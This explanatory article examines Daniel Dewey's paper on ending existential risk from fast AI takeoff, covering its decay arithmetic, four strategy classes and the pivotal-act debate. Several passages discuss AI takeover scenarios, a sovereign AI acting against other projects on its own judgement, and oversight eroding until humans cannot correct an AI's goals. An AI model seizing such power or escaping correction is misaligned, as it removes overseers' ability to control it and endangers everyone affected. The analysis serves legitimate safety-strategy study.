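# Daniel Dewey's four long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast AI takeoff

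## The paper and its central argument: repeated risk adds up

*Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015) is a paper by Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, on how humanity might get through the invention of very powerful artificial intelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that happens too quickly for society to respond. Dewey starts from the possibility that someday every project building advanced AI will carry some chance of causing an existential catastrophe through a fast takeoff. In that case, one safe project is not enough, because the odds of avoiding catastrophe shrink with each further project until something ends the dangerous period. Dewey finds four classes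 of strategy that could plausibly end it: international coordination, an AI acting on its own judgement, a group of people using powerful AI, or some other decisive technological lead.

### From slides to chapter

Dewey (2014) presented a rougher version of this idea in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, a set of twenty slides from May 2014. He described a path to accidental catastrophe in which someone builds a system with extremely powerful inference and planning, then accidentally misuses it. The system adopts goals that help with almost any task, such as improving itself, gathering resources and protecting itself, and the side effects spread across the world. Dewey wrote that such an accident becomes likely over many uses.

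The slides then listed possible remedies: safety engineering, regulation, and "radical solutions" such as extreme surveillance or a controlled intelligence explosion with humane values built in. Dewey judged it "probably too hard" to plan and carry out a complete solution, because too little information was available. He recommended incremental work instead, so that people in the future would know more about the risks, coordinate better and have more technical safety knowledge. His model was climate science, where useful work began long before anyone had a solution, and he acknowledged that the process might take tens to hundreds of years.

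The paper returns to the question of complete solutions, sorting them into classes without proposing a plan. A draft was online by June 2015, when a reader linked to it in a public Q&A with Nate Soares, the new executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit working on AI safety. The reader expected Soares to accept the "exponential decay model" and asked for his reasons if he didn't. Soares (2015), in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, replied only "I mostly agree with Daniel's paper", which shows little more than that the argument appealed to people in that circle.

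The final version of Dewey's paper is chapter 11 (pages 243–266) of *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2016). Müller explains that the publisher proposed turning a journal issue into a book with some recent material added, and he lists Dewey's chapter among the new contributions. The publisher's advance page gave 9 December 2015 as the publication date, and the Future of Humanity Institute announced the chapter a week later. The book is dated 2016, so citations of the paper vary between the two years.

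### Bostrom's terms, and a question they leave open

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute where Dewey worked. Bostrom measures a takeoff from when a machine matches an ordinary adult in general intelligence to when it vastly exceeds all of humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, summarises his three speeds: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

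Bostrom takes the faster cases seriously because he models the growth rate of a system's intelligence as "optimization power" (the skilled design effort applied to it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). Once the system does most of the design work itself, each gain adds to the effort behind the next. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. In Bostrom's worked example, a system that had been doubling in capability every 18 months takes over most of its own improvement. It doubles again after 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 18 months.

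Bostrom's "control problem" is how to ensure that a superintelligent system does what its makers intend, or at least causes no catastrophe. His term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A "singleton", as he defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enforces itself.

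Bostrom connects these ideas by comparing the length of a takeoff with the lead one project might have over the next. In six strategic technology races of the twentieth century, including those for the fission bomb and the first satellites, the leader was about one to sixty months ahead of its nearest follower. A takeoff lasting days would be shorter than almost any such lead, so the first project would finish its takeoff before the second began. It could then have a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a singleton.

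The first project might not use its advantage to stop the others. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet bomb. Bostrom lists reasons a human organisation might hold back in the same way, including risk aversion, moral limits and confusion about what would follow. Suppose the first project solves the control problem for its own system, and its owners use that system to cure diseases or make money. A second project has its own code, staff and deadlines, so the first project's success doesn't make the second system safe unless the first project shares what it learned and the second uses it, or somebody stops the second project. Bostrom's singleton is one way to stop it, and Dewey's paper is about the ways in general.

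### The argument, premise by premise

Dewey's abstract argues that if each project carries some risk, our chances of survival "decay exponentially until the period of risk is ended". The full argument has about five premises.

1. From some date on, AI projects can set off a fast takeoff, and each has some probability p of ending in existential catastrophe.
2. New projects keep coming.
3. The probability p does not fall as they do.
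4. The outcome of one project does not change the risk of the next.
5. An existential catastrophe is permanent, so humanity has to survive every project. Surviving most of them is no use.

The chance of surviving one project is then 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The following numbers are illustrations, not Dewey's. If p is 10%, the chance of survival is about 35% after 10 projects and 12% after 20. If p is 1%, the chance of survival falls to half after about 69 projects. Müller remarks in his editorial that a 3% chance of a crash would be reason enough to get off a plane. In the decay argument, humanity takes such a risk repeatedly, and at 3% per flight the chance of surviving every flight falls below half on the twenty-third.

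The formula depends on the number of projects rather than elapsed time, so the rate at which projects start matters as much as p does. If each project carries a 1% risk, humanity's chance of avoiding existential catastrophe falls to one half after 69 years at one project a year, or after seven years at ten a year. If one project starts in the first year and the number of new projects doubles annually, the chance also falls to one half in the seventh year.

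The paper counts risk per project, whereas the 2014 slides counted it per use of a powerful system. One project may run its system millions of times, and if each use carries a separate risk, shutting down every rival would not stop that risk from adding up. The argument for ending the risk period by limiting who builds AI works best if most of the danger lies in building it.

### When the decay stops

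The argument doesn't need its fourth premise, independence, which looks doubtful because AI projects share methods, training data and often staff. Let h₁ be the risk from the first project, h₂ the risk from the second given that the first went safely, and so on. The chance of surviving n projects is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), whether or not the projects are independent. If these conditional risks stay above some fixed level greater than zero, however low, the chance of survival approaches zero as the number of projects grows. If nobody ends the risk period, humanity can avoid this only if the conditional risks fall fast enough that their sum stays finite, so the argument depends on the third premise.

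| Assumed risk per project | Survival after 10 | Survival after 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 12% | 0 |
| Always 1% | 90% | 82% | 0 |
| 10%, then half as much each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the project's number) | 74% | 69% | 0, very slowly |
| Even chance of 20% every time or 0% every time | 55% | 51% | 50% |

If risk starts at 10% and halves with each project, the chance of survival levels off near 81% and the risk period fades out by itself. The conclusion that somebody must end it is then false, at least as a claim about avoiding near-certain doom. Ending the period after the first project would still be worth a lot, because it would raise the chance of survival from 81% to 90%, but that doesn't make it necessary for avoiding near-certain doom. More than half of the total risk comes from the first project,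 so effort would achieve more by making that project safe than by suppressing later ones.

Risk could fall from one project to the next, since safety knowledge accumulates and a method that works could spread, but it may not keep halving. As AI gets cheaper to build, some of the people building it will have less money, less skill or less patience for precautions, and Dewey expects that many projects may be unable or unwilling to pay for a robust solution. The fourth row of the table also shows that a steady improvement may not be enough. If each project's risk falls only in inverse proportion to the number of projects so far, the chance of survival still drifts to zero, although it takes more than 500 projects to fall below one half, which is slow enough that the danger is largely postponed in practice.

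The last row shows the effect of correlation between the projects' risks. Suppose AI is either dangerous in a way that gives every project a 20% risk, or not dangerous at all, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The first project's risk is 10%, the same as in the top row, but the chance of surviving 20 projects is about 51% instead of 12%, because repeated projects add risk only if AI is dangerous. Each safe project is also evidence that AI is not dangerous. After ten of them, the probability that it is dangerous has dropped from 50% to about 10%, so the eleventh project's risk is about 2%.

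This weakens the case for drastic action later much more than the case for early action. Ending the risk period before the first project raises the chance of survival from roughly a half to one. After ten safe projects, ending it has only about a 10% chance of achieving anything, and some ways of ending it could be dangerous themselves.

Correlation between failures lowers the total risk when every project must go well, because it concentrates the failures in fewer possible worlds, but it raises the risk when only one safeguard needs to work. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four such safeguards: AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, people ban it, its goals are harmless, or people detect and disable the harmful systems. If each safeguard failed half the time and independently, all four would fail together about 6% of the time. If they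 shared the same weaknesses, that figure could be as high as 50%.

The premise can also fail because the yearly danger rises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which nobody mitigates the risk and the yearly danger of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption. If the economy grows exponentially, the danger then rises by the same amount every year. In the long run, the probability of survival falls faster than exponentially. In the simplest version, the expected time to extinction is √(π/2εg), where g is the growth rate and ε is the strength of the link between consumption and danger. With g at 3% and ε at 0.01 (again only an illustration), that is about 72 years, compared with 100 years for a constant yearly danger of 1%. If the danger from AI behaves like this, waiting for it to fade is a bad policy because the danger keeps rising.

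A blunter objection rejects the first premise. J. Mark Bishop, who wrote the chapter after Dewey's in Müller's book, sees no good reason to worry about existential risk from AI. According to Müller, Bishop thinks machines will not reach superhuman ability because they will lack consciousness, understanding and insight. If he is right, p is zero and so is the total risk. Dewey's argument is conditional, and the arithmetic does not show that its condition is true.

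The argument supports a weaker conclusion than its exponential form suggests. Over 20 projects, humanity has an 82% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if each project carries a 1% risk, and an 81% chance if the risk starts at 10% and halves with each project. Someone would need to end the risk period only in the first case, since in the second the risk shrinks toward zero on its own, but people living through the early projects would have trouble telling which case they were in.

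### Fast takeoff in late 2026

In 2015 Soares fairly strongly expected a fast takeoff. He thought few things, such as a severe hardware shortage, could keep a system better than humans at designing AI from rapidly improving itself. There was almost no direct evidence then, but there is some now because AI does a good deal of the work in AI research.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Also in November, the evaluation group METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the company's base models had improved at predicting unseen text about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Models have been less successful at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D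 yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reported that two leading models, asked to devise a training method to rival a recent human one they had not seen, achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain.

Forecasters have come to expect faster AI progress. In April, Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) announced the AI Futures Project's plans for quarterly updates on timelines and takeoff. In November, the project sharply shortened its forecasts. In the November update, every author thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

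This is very fast by any historical standard, but on Bostrom's scale it points to a moderate takeoff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, likewise predicts that AI research labour will compress decades of progress into "years or months". The record so far doesn't show any system going from human level to far beyond it in days, but it doesn't rule this out, because the feedback Bostrom described would be strongest at a stage that AI has not yet reached.

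A takeoff lasting months would change the argument's premises more than its arithmetic. Governments could notice a dangerous project and shut it down partway, which would lower p. Several projects could also be in takeoff at once, leaving little time to learn from one before facing the next. It is less clear that any single project would get far enough ahead to stop the others. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted it in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another instalment of the same reading group. Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, but saw little reason to think AI exceptional without them. Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

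Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued the opposite by analogy with historical cases, while conceding that this was at best one argument among many. Bostrom had already given a numerical version. In his example, a takeoff lasts twelve months, and the system drives most of its own improvement only in the last three. A leader with a six-month head start would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's system begins to drive its own progress.

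## The conditions a strategy must meet, and the four that might

A project with a three-month lead still needs a plan for using it. Dewey expects any effective plan for ending the risk period to face three difficulties: governments may get involved, controlling a powerful AI takes work beyond building it, and many projects may be unable or unwilling to do that work.

### Three conditions

A resilient plan would still work if governments became involved. Dewey lists nationalised projects, regulation and restriction as forms of involvement, and each could disrupt a different plan. If a state takes over the leading company, a plan that relied on the founders' good intentions would then rely on officials and generals. Regulation slows the projects that comply, so a careful project may lose its lead to a careless rival abroad. Restriction could stop researchers from publishing their work, including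 safety methods that other projects would have copied.

The extra work of controlling an AI matters because it takes time. If two projects are equally good at building AI, and controlling it takes another six months, the project that does the extra work finishes six months after the one that skips it. A careful project needs a head start longer than the extra work takes, or a way to make the others wait. A six-month delay would have lost the leader its lead in some of Bostrom's historical races but not in others.

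Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) write in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a race could lead developers to invest less in safety research, accept fewer delays for testing, and avoid control methods that need more computing power or hamper performance. The need for extra computing power is especially awkward because it persists after somebody has solved the control problem, so a project that has the solution could still do better in the race without using it.

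Teams that are unable to build AI safely need a different remedy from teams that are unwilling to. Giving away a safe design helps a team that lacks money or skill, but not one that thinks the danger is exaggerated or would rather take the risk than lose the race. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a free method removes that risk completely, but one project in every ten refuses to use it. Humanity's chance of survival then falls to 35% after 100 projects instead of after 10, and it keeps falling as more projects refuse.

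Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* makes the same point by calling AI alignment a "local" solution, because it makes one AI safe. It becomes a "global" solution only if something, such as an international agreement, spreads it to every other AI, or if the first AI to use it becomes the only global power.

### The export controls of June 2026

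A government can quickly interrupt a leading project. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

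Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, attributes the shutdown of Fable 5, one of the models, to worries about domestic cybersecurity. In Leicht's account, the administration chose export controls because they were the strongest tool it had at short notice.

If Anthropic had been relying on those models to end the risk period, a government with no opinion about that plan would have interrupted it for nineteen days, longer than many of the takeoffs Bostrom calls fast. The damage to a real plan might be smaller, since taking a model off the market doesn't necessarily stop a company from training the next one. Still, a plan that works only if the government leaves a private company alone fails Dewey's condition.

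The episode also shows that a government can act against a leading AI company when it wants to, which could help some strategies. It is weaker evidence that governments will want to act against the risk of a fast takeoff, since this government was worried about something else. It also doesn't suggest much readiness to cooperate. Leicht writes that the administration didn't seriously consider the effects on allies, who lost access anyway.

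### Two resources

Dewey suggests that a strategy could draw on the capabilities of powerful AI and on the incentives and abilities that governments will have to reduce the risk. But an AI able to find and disable every dangerous project could itself cause a catastrophe, so a plan that uses one must first solve what Dewey calls "some form of the control problem". Governments can pass laws, inspect data centres and send troops, and they have strong reason to keep their citizens alive, but they would also like to have the most powerful AI before their rivals do.

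Dewey had no strong favourite among the four classes. Their names are somewhat open to interpretation, but one workable reading defines each class by who ends the risk period and how.

| Class | Who stops later projects | By what means | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| International coordination | Governments acting together | Agreed limits with inspection and enforcement, or a single joint project | Enough trust or verification for states to hold back |
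| Sovereign AI | An AI acting on its own judgement | Its own superior capabilities | Goals that are safe without supervision |
| AI-empowered project | A group of people, public or private | Powerful AI under their orders | An AI that reliably follows orders, and people fit to give them |
| Other decisive technological advantage | Whoever holds the technology | A large lead in something other than AI | The technology itself, before dangerous AI arrives |

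### International coordination

For a treaty to work, governments first have to agree that the danger is real. Turchin and Denkenberger think this would take credible warnings, perhaps a series of worsening epidemics of AI-driven computer viruses, but they note that nobody agrees on what would count. Governments then have to decide which work to forbid and find something they can inspect. The scarcest input Turchin and Denkenberger consider is chip factories, of which the world had about 200 when they wrote, each costing billions of dollars. Closing them might not be enough, because the world probably already has the computers needed to build dangerous AI.

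Somebody also has to deal with cheating. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects its members' nuclear programmes. When inspections fail, coalitions of states turn to sanctions or, as in Iraq, to force. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI agency would need much tighter and faster controls, and would in effect be a world government designed to contain AI. They think such an agency is unlikely to be created unless a spectacular accident happens first.

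One advantage of this route is that governments can start before anyone has solved the control problem. But a ban only delays the danger, so governments must either keep it forever or use the delay to find a solution.

The most likely failure is that states cheat or fear that others will. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that states cannot reliably forgo the military advantages of AI while their adversaries might defect. As one remedy, it considers moving all transformative AI development into a single global project, which would remove the competitors but concentrate so much power that "the cure might be worse than the disease".

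The strength of this objection depends on what governments believe about the risk. A government would gain nothing by cheating if it expected any project, including its own, to kill its citizens. But one that put its own project's risk at 1%, and thought a rival's victory nearly as bad as extinction, would be tempted to cheat and would expect its rival to be tempted too. A treaty could therefore collapse even if every government wanted to avoid extinction, because they disagreed about how likely it was.

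### Sovereign AI

In the sovereign AI strategy, a project makes one very large decision, to build a system with broad goals and let it make all later decisions. The system gains a decisive strategic advantage through a fast takeoff or a long head start. It then stops other dangerous projects without being told to, because doing so serves its goals. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a superintelligent AI could unite the world without a military takeover by being very good at finding agreements that benefit everyone.

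This strategy needs the most complete solution to the control problem. The AI's goals must lead it to act as intended even in situations its makers never imagined, and it must keep those goals as it improves itself. But the outcome doesn't depend on officials staying honest or a treaty surviving the next election. Governments could still seize or shut down the project before launch, but they would have little power over the AI afterwards.

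The most likely failure is that the goals are slightly wrong and nobody can correct them by the time anyone notices. The makers could ask the system to describe its plans before it acts, but this might not help much. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, from the same online reading group as the instalments above, explains that the future is too big for an AI to describe in full, so it has to choose which details to mention. If it unknowingly misunderstands human values, it won't know which details people would object to.

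### AI-empowered project

In an AI-empowered project, humans still make the decisions. Its members build AI that can carry out limited tasks, such as finding hidden data centres, breaking into computer networks or designing weapons, and use it to find and stop other dangerous projects. Bostrom and colleagues mention that the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could stabilise the world by putting the dangerous technology under central control, or by setting up monitoring good enough to catch destructive uses in time.

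The AI might not have to be superintelligent. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Kaj Sotala's argument that an AI that doesn't improve itself could still provide a decisive advantage if it were good enough at designing weapons or planning political strategy. A project could then avoid the most unpredictable part of AI development. They add that a superpower would be closest to such an advantage, because it already has nuclear weapons, secret intelligence and a great deal of money. This class of strategies therefore remains fairly workable if a state nationalises the leading project, since the state can carry out the same plan, though perhaps for its own purposes.

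The control problem is also smaller here, at least in theory, because the AI only has to follow orders reliably over a limited range of tasks and doesn't need to know what a good future looks like. But human oversight takes time. *Superintelligence 15* contrasts an AI that checks in with people once a day, which would cause little delay, with one whose overseers must understand every decision about its internal resources, which could be very slow. If a rival accepts less oversight, the people running the project will be tempted to do the same.

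The project is most likely to fail because of people. Its members may abuse their power, or hesitate until they lose their lead. Other states may also try to stop the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to retaliate. If they retaliate early enough, the project never gains the advantage it depends on.

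### Other decisive technological advantage

Dewey's fourth class of strategies could use any technology that gives its holder enough of a lead to monitor the world and shut down dangerous AI projects, much as an AI-empowered project would. Two candidates are whole brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, and manufacturing so advanced that its owner could outproduce and outfight everyone else. The technology has to arrive before dangerous AI, and developing it must not bring dangerous AI any closer.

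Brain emulation may fail on both counts. In his 2015 Q&A, Soares said emulation would be hard to reach, and that rough scans and partial simulations would probably teach researchers enough to build brain-inspired AI first. He thought that reaching emulation before anyone built such an AI would take a very large amount of global coordination. If so, this version of the fourth class depends on governments already having done much of what the first class requires.

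The class also looks narrower in 2026 than it did in 2015, because AI now does a good deal of research. A manufacturing breakthrough large enough to let its owner dominate the world would quite likely come from a project that already had very powerful AI and owed its manufacturing lead to that AI.

### Bostrom's types of AI, and what Dewey adds

Bostrom also divides AI systems into types he calls castes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of goals that may be long-range. According to the summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 15*, each type could more or less imitate the others, so they differ more in how their makers try to keep them safe than in what they can ultimately do.

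Dewey's sovereign AI class resembles Bostrom's sovereign but isn't identical to it. *Superintelligence 15* points out that an AI working autonomously in an office, with no aim of controlling the world, would count as a sovereign in Bostrom's sense. Such an AI couldn't stop anyone else's project. Dewey's scheme has no separate classes for oracles and genies, because an AI-empowered project could use either. The project's members might ask an oracle to design a surveillance system and then build it themselves, or order a genie to build it. A treaty organisation could do the same.

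A perfectly safe oracle whose makers only sell answers to customers fits into Bostrom's scheme but not Dewey's, because Dewey classifies strategies by how they stop later projects.

Any of the four strategies could result in a singleton, so the term doesn't identify a strategy. Writers also disagree about what counts as one. Under Bostrom's definition, a sufficiently binding agreement between states can be a singleton. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes a singleton as an AI that keeps improving itself until it has effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. In that paper, a treaty that halts self-improvement before this point leads to a "multipolar" world, with no singleton. The same treaty could be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, but Dewey's scheme classes it as international coordination either way.

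Dewey's 2014 slides listed safety engineering as a possible solution. In the paper, he treats solving the control problem as work that a strategy must account for, no longer as a solution by itself. Of the other remedies on the slides, regulation and surveillance fit most naturally under international coordination, and the "controlled, humane-valued explosion" under sovereign AI. The slides had no separate entry for a group of people who use powerful AI to stop everyone else.

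Soares did not draw that distinction either. He saw two paths to a good outcome: a great deal of global coordination, or an aligned AI powerful enough to prevent dangerous systems from taking off. The second path combines Dewey's sovereign AI and AI-empowered project. The difference between them matters in practice because people must be able to trust a sovereign AI with the future, whereas an AI-empowered project needs trustworthy people in charge of the AI.

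In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) complained that the strategic chapters of Bostrom's book offered few concrete suggestions. For example, he said Bostrom stressed collaboration between AI projects without explaining how to bring it about in a competitive market. Dewey's four classes of strategy only partly answer this complaint, because they aren't detailed plans. But they make it easier to spot a plan with a missing step, since each class must include a way to deal with the next AI project.

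### Hard cases

A treaty organisation might use AI to find and shut down illegal projects. If the member states decide what is illegal and can call off the enforcement, this is international coordination with AI as a tool. If they give the AI the treaty's aims and can no longer overrule it, they have launched a sovereign AI. The states would need to solve the control problem to some degree in both cases, so adding AI enforcement gives up one of the main advantages of a treaty.

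A single order can also blur the line between genies and sovereigns, which Bostrom thinks is thin. "Stop every dangerous AI project" is a command to a genie, but carrying it out could take decades and involve millions of judgements about what counts as dangerous. Where a strategy falls in Dewey's classes depends on how many of those judgements people still make, and whether they could reverse the ones they don't like.

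A national project that hands decisions to its AI changes from an AI-empowered project into a sovereign AI. Officials might review every recommendation at first, then only the important ones, and eventually approve whatever the system proposes because checking takes too long. Even if the law still puts a minister in charge, the AI's goals must be safe without supervision from the day officials stop making real decisions, which could be years before anyone announces a handover.

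Brain emulation is harder to classify. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a human upload, a person's mind copied into a computer, that runs on very fast hardware and gains power over the world by designing weapons and manipulating people. They call it an "AI king" and group it with AI solutions. In Dewey's scheme it fits better under other decisive technological advantage, provided that its power comes from running a human mind faster. Safety then depends mainly on whether the person is trustworthy and stays that way after copying. If emulated researchers instead build a new AI and use it to stop everyone else, they are an AI-empowered project. Similarly, a lead in advanced manufacturing that engineers gained without powerful AI belongs under other decisive technological advantage, but if an AI designed the factories and its owners direct their use, the strategy is an AI-empowered project.

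## Pivotal acts: who should end the risk period, and by what right

Dewey sorts the strategies without ranking them. During the June 2015 Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, the reader who had brought up his paper asked Soares which of the four he or MIRI preferred. The reader had the impression that MIRI and Dewey's institute both saw an aligned sovereign AI, one whose goals match what people want, as the end goal. Dewey replied in the comments that there was "no strongly favored strategy", giving this as his own view and what he believed was the typical view at his institute. He thought all of them looked very hard to achieve, so he wanted to keep them open, along with any that nobody had thought of yet. He also thought most work in the field, including MIRI's, helped with the first three.

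Of his two paths, Soares thought an aligned AI was slightly more promising than global coordination, though he strongly supported attempts to make coordination easier. Asked which work was most neglected, he named policy and international coordination, because an arms race makes it much harder to ensure that anyone builds an aligned AI. Dewey read Soares's answers as a weak preference for a sovereign AI or an AI-empowered project over a treaty.

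Keeping every option open has drawbacks, because work on one strategy can make another harder. Soares accepted that MIRI's theoretical research might bring powerful AI sooner, but said he would rather have ten years and systems built on solid foundations than twenty years and systems made of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". That trade is reasonable for someone who expects to rely on an aligned AI, but it leaves someone who hopes for a treaty with ten fewer years to negotiate.

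### What counts as a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave the AI-first approach its best-known name, the "pivotal act". This is an action, usually imagined as done with the first powerful aligned AI, that stops others from later building a catastrophic one. Yudkowsky defined the term more broadly in *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, to cover actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021, researchers used it for good events that secure a win or make one much more likely. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) describes how the term spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, mostly among people who picked it up from context without reading the definition.

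Yudkowsky wanted the definition to be strict because people are tempted to stretch it. Almost any research helps with AI safety through some chain of effects. For example, a paper on unemployed truckers might help the economy, which might make countries friendlier, which might make an arms race less likely. He compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until one of its few aces, which represent superintelligences, appears. The ace can be red (a good outcome) or black (a catastrophe). A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal.

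Yudkowsky's deck resembles Dewey's series of risky projects, but in Dewey's decay argument a safe project leaves the next one as dangerous as before. A red ace ends the game, as a successful sovereign AI would end the risk period. An AI that only cures cancer is an ordinary card, so the dealing continues.

The two concepts therefore overlap without matching, as some of Yudkowsky's examples show.

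| Event | Yudkowsky's judgement | Place in Dewey's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| People use a limited AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences | Pivotal | AI-empowered project |
| People use a limited AI to upload researchers and run them very fast | Pivotal | A step towards a strategy, since other projects continue |
| Some humans become far more intelligent than anyone alive today | Pivotal | Other decisive technological advantage, if they use it to stop other projects |
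| A world government closely monitors dangerous technologies | Borderline | International coordination |

In the uploading example, fifty researchers run at 10,000 times normal speed, so each would do about 27 years of thinking per day. They might still fail to solve the control problem, and uploading them would not by itself affect rival projects. Yudkowsky counts it as pivotal because it changes the odds so much. Dewey's standard is stricter here, since a strategy has to end the risk period. But he is more willing to count government action, because international coordination is one of his four strategies and only a borderline case for Yudkowsky.

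Most pivotal acts are AI-empowered projects, because people choose the task and the AI carries it out. A sovereign AI is a more ambitious way to end the risk period, because it also takes over the choices that come afterwards. Rob Bensinger of MIRI described the trade-off in the 2015 Q&A: an AI that resists misuse by its users is also harder for them to correct when it is wrong.

### The acute risk period

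*MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2017) made the idea part of a larger plan, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. MIRI argued that to choose that future well, humanity needs a stable period to think and to learn how to align fully autonomous AI. Somebody first has to end what MIRI calls the "acute risk period", because people who make irreversible decisions under severe time pressure are likely to get them badly wrong.

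MIRI expected a new technology to end the risk period, and thought the most likely way to get that technology in time was to have AI develop it. The AI would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one with broadly human-like ability across many fields. It would perform a small set of concrete engineering tasks and have only the capabilities those tasks required. MIRI called this "minimal aligned AGI". Some readers thought this meant developers should do only minimal alignment work, so MIRI explained that it wanted minimal capabilities and as much safety work as possible.

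The project running the AI would need good security, a trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and enough of a lead to spend time on safety. Its developers would also have to understand what each part of the system was doing. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions, and it was not proposing to build the AI itself. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the list described the most plausible way for things to go well.

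MIRI's text uses the phrase "AI-empowered project", Dewey's name for his third class, and its acute risk period is close to his period of risk. The text doesn't mention Dewey, so the shared wording doesn't establish that MIRI took the idea from him. Dewey's four classes are ways to end the period, while MIRI is just as interested in what people do with the time they gain. MIRI would delay building a sovereign AI until the stable period, when people will have had longer to work out what its goals should be.

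### The case for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) contains the best-known argument that somebody must perform a pivotal act. It can be set out in five steps.

1. Rivals catch up quickly. In Yudkowsky's example, five other actors can destroy the world two years after the leader can.
2. Restraint by the most powerful actors only delays the danger, because better hardware and algorithms let weaker actors catch up. A lasting halt would require both kinds of progress to stop everywhere.
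3. An AI too weak to be dangerous doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.
4. No task is easy enough for a harmless AI and still powerful enough to stop every other project. If there were one, people could do it now, without waiting for AI.
5. The first actors with powerful AI must therefore use it for something large and dangerous while there are still few of them.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips companies use to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it because it would take slightly more power than a pivotal act requires, and because he expects every real pivotal act to be politically unacceptable.

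Yudkowsky's urgency comes mostly from how dangerous he thinks each project is. If the five followers each carried a 1% risk, humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving all of them. At 10% each, the chance would be 59%, and at 90% it would be one in 100,000. Yudkowsky thinks an AGI built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so his conclusion requires only one careless follower. He would accept a pivotal AI with a slightly less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, which makes sense only if the alternative is close to certain death.

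The fourth step is open to doubt. People may be failing to stop dangerous projects because they don't believe in the danger. If so, they need evidence, and a fairly weak AI might provide it without overpowering anyone.

### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, makes roughly this point in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and probably will if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one. But he denies that the first company should therefore shut the others down by force. He argues that the company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

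Critch also objects that planning a pivotal act does harm in the years before the act. A laboratory that plans to sabotage its competitors has to hire people who will carry out the sabotage, or at least tolerate it. Such people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and as the staff grows they will start to distrust each other. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. The plan is also hard to keep secret, because employees leave and talk. Rivals who hear of it will fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and will race harder and take more risks.

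In the decay argument, the intention to perform a pivotal act could raise the risk of every project, including those that finish before the act. Critch does not estimate the size of this effect. In 2022 he thought that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not hold the pivotal-act philosophy, so he was mainly predicting what would happen if a leading company adopted it.

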